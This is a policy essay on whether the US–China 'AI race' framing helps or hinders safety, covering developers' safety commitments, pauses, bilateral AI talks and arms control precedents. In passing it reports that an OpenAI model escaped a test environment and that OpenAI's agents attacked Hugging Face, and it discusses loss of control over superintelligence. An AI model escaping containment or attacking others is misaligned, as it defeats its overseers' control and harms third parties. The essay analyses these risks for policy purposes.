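The Armstrong model includes a disaster without explaining what it might be. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford describe specific dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument the view of racing advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that these beliefs make racing extremely dangerous because it risks a war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the country that wins.

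Loss of control means people can no longer restrain an AI that acts in ways they didn't intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if the racers' own assumptions are right. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve extremely fast, or rivals would catch up before it gave anyone a decisive advantage. Researchers would then have little time to develop ways to control it, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail. A race would take still more people and money away from that work.

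They also challenge the idea that a lead gives the leader time for safety. If China believed that America was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack American data centres first. China would be less likely to attack if it thought it could still win, but that would require a close race, which would leave America without the extra time for safety. In the Armstrong model, a bigger lead is always safer because nobody can respond to falling behind by starting a war.

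This part of the argument depends on how China would behave. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think a government might take the risk if it could see the other side's AI improving explosively. If they're right, America could build a lead without provoking an attack, but might have trouble using it at the end.

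Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of the system. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10 per cent risk, even though losing control could mean the end of humanity. By the same reasoning, it would wait if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 per cent. An official who exaggerates how hard China is racing could therefore persuade a rational government to accept a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that could end humanity.

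They reply that the United States doesn't have to treat China's conduct as fixed. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read the usual way, their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their text only makes sense if the racing country gets it.) With these numbers, a country can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

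The one-in-nine figure comes from illustrative numbers and isn't an estimate. As with the invented scores for Beijing, a leader who valued winning alone above mutual restraint would race anyway. The argument works best with leaders who take loss of control seriously, but President Trump has called worries about it a "hoax".

Rendall and colleagues add that the least careful developer may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The more projects there are, the more likely it is that one developer will underestimate the danger and go ahead. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a race could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt chaired the security commission and Wang bought the newspaper advertisement about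 winning "the AI War", so some of the race's best-known promoters recognise this danger.

Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States could "cash in" part of a lead in AI by doing extra safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed an American government would want to do this, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

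The objection is a good one, since a lead allows caution without motivating it. In the Armstrong model, the leader always uses its lead for safety because it fears a disaster and has no better use for the lead. A real leader might prefer to use it to get further ahead. The lead still has some value, because a later government might use it differently, but people who defend chip controls as a safety policy need to say who would decide to slow down, and when.

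### Promises that depend on competitors

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the company's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

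Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible companies might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new policy replaces a fixed trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses.

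Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept through four further revisions between April and July. OpenAI had changed its own policy in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's reasoning fits the Armstrong model well, because a developer with no lead falls behind if it is careful. The model also supports a partial defence of the company. A follower overtakes by being less careful than the leader, so the result may be worse if a fairly careful company stops and lets someone else win. But if the top two companies are level and each waits for the other to slow down first, neither will slow down.

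Critics doubted that competition had forced Anthropic to change its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. He thinks the Wall Street Journal wasn't wrong to attribute the change to competitive pressure, but that it left a lot out.

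Anthropic did not single out China when it described that pressure. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Those competitors could include DeepSeek, but the explanation would make just as much sense if China had no AI companies.

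### The pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI soon showed that a developer could slow down anyway. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some of its training on models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while the company made its research systems more secure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI said it had acted because the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. Earlier that summer, one of its models had escaped a test environment in the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta was speeding up at the time, as the headline suggests.

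In September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call*. Employees of AI companies had also called for a slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported slowing down too, though NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) points out that the executives didn't all agree on how to do it.

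President Trump refused, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In a phone call that Jensen Huang put on speaker at an industry summit, Trump said, "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world." Trump was clearly using the race to argue against caution, but he was arguing against several of the companies that critics accuse of inventing the narrative.

Amodei had not given up the race either. He wanted to combine a slower pace with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. In the Armstrong model's terms, he wanted to reduce the pressure between American companies while increasing their lead over China. China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering,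 which suggests that the plan to increase that lead may have raised enmity.

Smaller companies suspected the leaders of protecting themselves. David Bellamy, who works at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. The AI company Perplexity advised scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation "that protects its market position". Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow development.

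This is the same charge of self-interest, now directed at people who want to slow down. It has the same weakness, because a freeze could both help Anthropic commercially and be necessary. The lawsuit raises a more practical problem, which is that companies may break competition law if they privately agree to stop racing each other.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued.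 Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

Anthropic paused voluntarily nine months after giving up its promise to pause. This counts against the strongest version of the model, in which a leader that takes any extra precaution loses. But the delay was short, and Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. A company with less money might not have felt able to do the same.

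### Was the pressure Chinese or American?

Trump's objection assumes that China would keep the same pace if America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it probably wouldn't, because Chinese developers benefit from following American ones closely. They train on the answers of American models, copy efficiency improvements that others have already tested, and pick up ideas that leak. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

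If American companies held finished models back for another six months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead more, but according to the article, they would probably keep some of it. Anthropic's six-week delay is less than a quarter of the estimated gap. These are one analyst's estimates, and China could still get ahead if its developers learned to do without American models. But the estimates suggest that American companies have more room for caution with respect to China than race talk implies.

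American AI companies have less room to delay when competing with each other than with Chinese companies. If OpenAI holds back a model, Google can release one the next week, and customers can switch without worrying about foreign ownership. In 2024 several safety researchers resigned from leading American laboratories, including OpenAI, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. They left before DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many Americans that China had nearly caught up.

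Amodei's proposed remedy also suggests that he sees the pressure as largely domestic. He wants a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and submit to outside testing, with a regulator able to block dangerous models. Such a law would bind OpenAI and Meta but not DeepSeek in China, so it would make little sense if he thought Chinese competition was the main reason American companies hurried.

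Chinese companies put commercial pressure on American ones, especially over price. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from about 70 per cent to nearly 30 in a year. DeepSeek charges 14 cents to process an amount of text that costs $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, so this competition probably affects their revenue more than their decisions about how long to test their best models. It could begin to affect those decisions if cheap Chinese models became good enough for most customers.

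Present evidence suggests that American developers hurry mainly because they compete with one another, and they would probably do so even if no politician ever mentioned China. Race talk may matter more by making them harder to slow down. A law that slowed all American developers would let each one slow down without falling behind the others, but the usual objection to such a law is that China would win.

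## Does race talk make international agreement harder?

If China accepted similar safety rules, opponents of American safety rules could no longer say that they only help China. Critics of the race narrative think it makes an agreement on such rules harder to reach. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Yet in September 2026, the same month President Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, the United States and China agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI.

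### How race talk could get in the way

Race talk may reduce trust. A government that agrees to hold back on dangerous AI has to trust the other side to do the same, which is harder if the other side keeps announcing that it means to dominate. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But the United States and China also distrust each other over Taiwan, hacking and trade. The American chip controls would remain even if politicians stopped mentioning a race, and Chinese officials probably learn more about American intentions from those controls than from speeches.

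Race talk may also weaken people who argue for safety inside each country. The main evidence is a remark from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The White House released its AI Action Plan at about the same time, and opened it by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

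The story is believable, but it comes from one remark by an unnamed person and doesn't show that anyone in Beijing dropped a safety proposal because of the plan. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI at the same conference. The proposal was easy for Beijing to make and made Washington look uncooperative, but it suggests Chinese officials could still talk about cooperation without embarrassment.

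Chinese advisers also have their own reasons to resist a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a December 2026 forum in Hong Kong, describes several who rejected Amodei's and Altman's calls for more caution. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything. He wanted regulators to restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. The experts still favoured working with the United States on safety. If they care mainly about development, gentler American language might not change their minds about slowing down.

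Politicians who meet with the other side can face political criticism. After Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. Sanders has survived decades of conservative criticism, so this probably did him little harm. A less secure legislator might turn down a similar invitation, though meetings avoided for this reason are hard to count.

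The political risk of meeting Chinese officials also depends on who meets them. Within months, Bessent himself was leading the American side in talks with China about AI, and by late November Trump had met Xi Jinping three times that year. Richard Nixon could go to Beijing in 1972 partly because he had spent much of his career attacking communism. Politicians known for race talk may likewise find it easier to defend a deal with China than politicians who have always opposed the narrative.

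Sometimes the obstacle is legal. Paul Triolo pointed out in The Cairo Review in 2025 that American blacklists had complicated Chinese organisations' participation in international AI conferences. Researchers from both countries met in Singapore that year to agree on priorities for safety research, but none of the leading Chinese AI companies attended.

Governments that see AI as a race may also agree only on general principles, or fail to agree even on those. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

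Race talk doesn't explain everything that went wrong in Paris. Britain didn't sign either, complaining that the statement was unclear about global governance and avoided hard national security questions. So the text was already weak before the Americans rejected it. Vance also spent much of his speech attacking European regulation, which his government disliked for reasons that had little to do with China.

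### What Washington and Beijing agreed anyway

| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | China, the United States and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Officials discussed AI risks but issued no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | They agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
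| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | They announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | By the American account, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human |

China signed the Bletchley declaration a year after Biden's first sweeping chip controls. It also attended talks with the United States in Geneva, where its delegation complained about American restrictions. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation.

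This record shows that race talk doesn't make agreement impossible. But the two governments might have achieved more without it, and so far they have promised each other very little. Their statement on nuclear weapons was welcome, but neither government had said it wanted to let AI launch them.

In 2026, a dangerous incident may have affected international agreement on AI more than rhetoric did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal AI dialogue with an emergency hotline. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during trade consultations.

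According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as agents that get out of control and non-state groups that misuse AI. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He doesn't seem to have believed that every delay would help China.

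Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They did not settle on one name for the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

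### The November talks

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The race therefore limited what he was willing to agree to.

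The hopes on the Chinese side were more detailed. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the governments first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. It also supports giving more countries a say.

In mid-November the governments had not publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack, which is the kind of mistake a hotline is supposed to prevent.

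On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, partly to stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, and Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

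Bessent then announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved in every major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called the American laboratories "our shield" and said they had to keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He evidently thinks the United States can race China and negotiate with it at the same time.

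There are good reasons to be cautious about the military agreement:

- The governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.
- Chinese officials promised to keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech report Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.
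- Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The agreement could mean that a commander must approve each strike, or only that someone must approve the whole campaign. Under the weaker reading, an army could use AI to pick a thousand targets and need only one approval for all of them.

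It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place on the date announced, or what the delegations decided if it did. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November. Three days before that date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri had proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a much bigger step than reporting accidents, because the American government would be discussing with China duties that Congress has not imposed at home. Trump had just told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

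### Arms control during an arms race

Rivals can negotiate during a real arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. They set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 they limited their missile launchers and missile defences, though both went on improving their weapons. They reached these agreements while pointing thousands of warheads at each other, so talk of an AI race can't be enough to rule out agreement.

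But some of the conditions that helped them don't exist for AI. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each came to accept that it could not win a nuclear war. Trump, by contrast, has dismissed worries about losing control of AI. Governments also controlled their own nuclear weapons, while private companies build the most capable AI. A president needs the legal power to limit American developers' training before he can promise Beijing that they will limit it.

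The biggest difference is verification, the ability to check that the other side is keeping its promises. During the Cold War, this ability largely determined what the treaties covered. Underground tests stayed out of the 1963 treaty because the two sides couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small test from an earthquake. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads, which they couldn't. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile.

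Governments also banned biological weapons in 1972 but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme.

Limits on AI, like bans on germ weapons, are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can spot a giant data centre, and one that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But an outside observer can't tell whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving online shoppers. Even counting chips is difficult when some are smuggled. Human control of weapons is harder still to check, because an army could remove the human step by changing its software.

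The more a government could gain by cheating on an agreement, the better verification has to be. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to a government, getting caught cheating is worth 2, and cheating without getting caught is worth 14. The government does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. Now suppose that successful cheating is worth 50, because the government would reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. The chance of getting caught would then have to be more than five in six.

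Race talk may obstruct agreement most seriously by making leaders demand stricter inspections. Leaders who think that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything will need far more intrusive inspections than leaders who expect a temporary lead in a useful technology. But the first group might be right about superintelligence. If so, strict inspections would be justified, and softer language would only make it easier to sign a treaty with inadequate inspections.

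Some agreements need hardly any verification. The United States can use a warning from China about a dangerous incident, and is no worse off if China says nothing. The same goes for comparing ways to test models. This may be why the two governments have started with these topics, and it suggests that they could go somewhat further without solving the problem of inspections, though a limit on training would be much harder.

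### Does engagement need a lead?

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper on competition with China that the United States is best able to engage China on AI safety when it has a large lead. The argument has some merit, because a country that is well ahead can more safely offer to slow down, and a rival that is far behind may have more reason to bargain.

Jeffrey Ding and Paul Triolo object that the chip controls meant to produce the lead also damage cooperation. Triolo argues that global guardrails cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American policy has blocked progress towards such guardrails. He recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He also doubts that China would agree to stop competing in return for a share of AI's benefits, and writes that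 anyone who expects it to is in for "a rude awakening".

Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan it would not otherwise have considered. He suggests that the United States could lower the tension by relaxing controls on the hardware used to run finished models. This would give Beijing a reason to take part, but it would also help Chinese companies serve more customers and, in time, compete better with American companies.

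The events of autumn 2026 don't fit a simple version of his argument. Beijing was still talking about AI three days after Washington imposed new controls. One economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought Xi was being friendly because he wanted to prevent more controls. If so, pressure can help bring China into talks. But China may not join them to discuss safety, and Chinese officials may lose interest if the controls stay.

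Beijing's patience also has a limit. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. It gave up discussions of a shared danger over a separate dispute, and could do the same over chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the latest curbs to test the friendlier relationship.

The Cold War offers some evidence about how a lead affects agreement, and it slightly favours the critics. In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb. The two countries did not limit their main nuclear missiles until 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. A government that is far behind may see an agreement as a way to keep it behind.

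Someone on Anthropic's side could reply that Stalin would probably have refused any offer, and could point to the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union signed it after the United States had placed new missiles in Europe, and while the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. So strength may help in negotiations, but the treaty doesn't show that a country needs a large lead in AI before negotiating.

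### What could replace the race?

Since 2018, critics have been looking for a better description than "race". The legal scholar Tiffany Li proposes regulatory collaboration, in which governments present AI as something to regulate together rather than a contest to win. This framing would suit problems that both countries already have, such as AI-assisted fraud.

Collaboration is harder where governments want different things from regulation. Few Americans would want to share China's rules on political content, for example. The countries could leave such subjects out of an agreement, but each omission would bring it closer to the general principles that critics already complain about.

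Triolo's plan is more specific. Besides direct talks about AGI, he wants to revive the Bletchley process with Britain as a mediator, and to invite Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety. He would also like all developers to publish their models' weights so that governments can see how far each has progressed. Publishing weights has a serious drawback, because developers can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Inviting Chinese companies could also be awkward, since American developers accuse some of them of copying American models.

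Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could begin building trust and common rules with China while the federal government moves slowly. The idea is plausible because the leading American developers are mostly in California. But a state can't sign a treaty, and it doesn't control the chip rules that Beijing objects to most.

Another model is civil aviation. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that AI could have safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as airlines do, without holding back innovation. The Soviet Union joined the international civil aviation body in 1970, so rival countries can share safety rules. However, compulsory reports would be much harder to enforce for AI, because a company can keep quiet about a system that misbehaves inside its own laboratory, while a plane crash is hard to hide.

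Some people describe the contest as one between people and machines. When officials in Washington ask who is winning the AI race, Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment answer that AI is winning. Even Alexandr Wang, who long promoted the race with China and is now at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. This description gives rivals a common interest, but it will persuade only leaders who believe the danger is real.

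Something similar did happen with nuclear weapons. At Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They needed two more years and a system of inspections inside each other's countries to reach the missile treaty.

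## What is the best case for staying ahead of China?

Anthropic supports talks with China about AI safety but wants the United States to be well ahead when they take place. Its paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) is probably the fullest recent case for an American lead. The case holds even if China isn't racing towards AGI, because China could end up in a strong position simply by its companies building good models and its army and police using them.

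Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a lasting contest on four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, and keeping politics stable while the economy changes. It thinks the first matters most. Anthropic soon uses the word itself, describing the competition as "in large part a race for compute". But if there is no finish line, a lead is useful only for what a country does with it while it lasts, which most talk of winning leaves out.

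### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic doesn't number its premises, but its argument needs five:

1. Transformative AI, which Anthropic pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", will probably exist by 2028.
2. It will quickly strengthen any army that has it, and it will make repression much cheaper.
3. The country with the best AI will have the most influence over the rules and norms for using it.
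4. Democracies should have that influence, not the Chinese Communist Party.
5. Compute mostly decides who builds the best AI, and the United States and its allies can limit how much of it China gets.

If all five are true, the United States should use its control over advanced chips now, so that it is 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028.

Anthropic expects transformative AI so soon because extra computing power has improved models predictably for more than a decade, and because developers increasingly use AI to build the next models. The company offers its own Mythos Preview as a sign of what is coming. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

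Anthropic argues that a government with a new AI capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drones, could put it to military use in "weeks, not years". AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could become a lead in many other fields. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, navies would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first been deployed. Those submarines will carry nuclear missiles, and they can deter an attack only if enemies can't find them.

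The argument about repression is the hardest part of the case to dismiss. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and the people given those orders can refuse. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in 1989 when the army changed sides. Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, describes a ruler with robotic police who never disobey, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and nearly perfect lie detectors. Such a ruler would have little reason to fear a coup or a revolt. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and Anthropic expects better AI to make this cheaper and far more pervasive.

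However, an American lead would mostly delay this inside China, not prevent it. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China still gets the capabilities of 2028's best American models in 2029 or 2030, and its police could then use them. A lead might protect people in other countries if it kept Chinese surveillance systems from dominating the world market.

The premise about rules and norms is vaguer. Anthropic expects a large lead to make the United States and its allies more attractive partners. More partners would mean a bigger market for American AI and a bigger coalition to set norms, which would strengthen the lead. This could happen, although other governments also care about price and how the United States treats them.

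### Does compute decide who leads?

Developers use compute to run experiments to find better methods, as well as to train and run models, so Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to lead to an advantage in methods. It cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if restrictions were tighter.

Chhabra (2025), who helped devise the chip controls under Biden and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can restrict that access, but it can't do much about China's supply of engineers, electricity or data.

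American developers already have far more chips and money than Chinese ones, yet they lead by only several months. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites, puts private American investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure (which leaves out much of the state's funding). If resources decided who leads, the American lead would probably be larger.

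Anthropic attributes the small gap to loopholes. Federal prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law at that time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

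Another explanation for the small gap is that Chinese developers have become good at getting more out of limited compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how the shortage of chips pushed them towards better algorithms and engineering. Anthropic replies that these improvements haven't been enough to make up for the missing compute. Closing the loopholes should widen the gap a lot if they are the main reason it is small, but less if efficiency is.

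ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely, which is at the low end of Anthropic's range. But one of those advantages is copying ideas that American companies have already tested, and chip controls can't prevent that. A lead of about a year therefore seems possible, but two years looks optimistic.

In the bad scenario, Chinese models in 2028 are only a few months behind American ones, and China gains by adopting AI faster and by selling good, cheap systems in poorer countries. Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models still trail by much the same gap as in 2026. So Anthropic has to persuade readers that a gap they can tolerate now would be disastrous in two years. Whether it would be depends on how powerful AI becomes by 2028 and how fast armies and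 businesses can use it.

### The arguments of 2024

Aschenbrenner had already used the 1991 Gulf War to explain why a lead of a year or two might matter so much. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

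He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, each year of lead would be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. He expects such a lead to be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

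The comparison leaves out that the coalition won the Gulf War partly because it had already built its weapons in large numbers and trained people to use them. A two-year lead in AI would at first produce only designs. Aschenbrenner relies on the robot factories to turn those designs into weapons quickly. Without them, the leader might still lack the weapons it had designed.

His view of chips also differed from the one Anthropic later took. In 2024 he thought that China could probably make enough adequate chips, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China had the advantage in electricity, having added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He worried most that Chinese spies would steal American algorithms or finished models, so he wanted the laboratories to improve their security immediately. If he was right,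 chip controls alone won't preserve the lead.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offered the "entente strategy" as his "current guess" at how democracies could keep the upper hand. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, so he wanted a coalition of democracies to use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, and to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Under this plan, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up competition and accepting the same offer. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

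He also hoped that democracies would use AI to get uncensored information into autocracies, which would give dissidents an advantage. He at least tried to explain how a lead could reduce repression inside China. Anthropic's 2026 paper has no equivalent. It specifies the length of the lead, adds measures against distillation and pays more attention to adoption, but leaves out the offer to share AI's benefits with rivals.

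Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a different deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Chinese leaders might agree to that, but they would probably regard Amodei's plan to defeat their censorship as an attack.

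### The Trump administration's version

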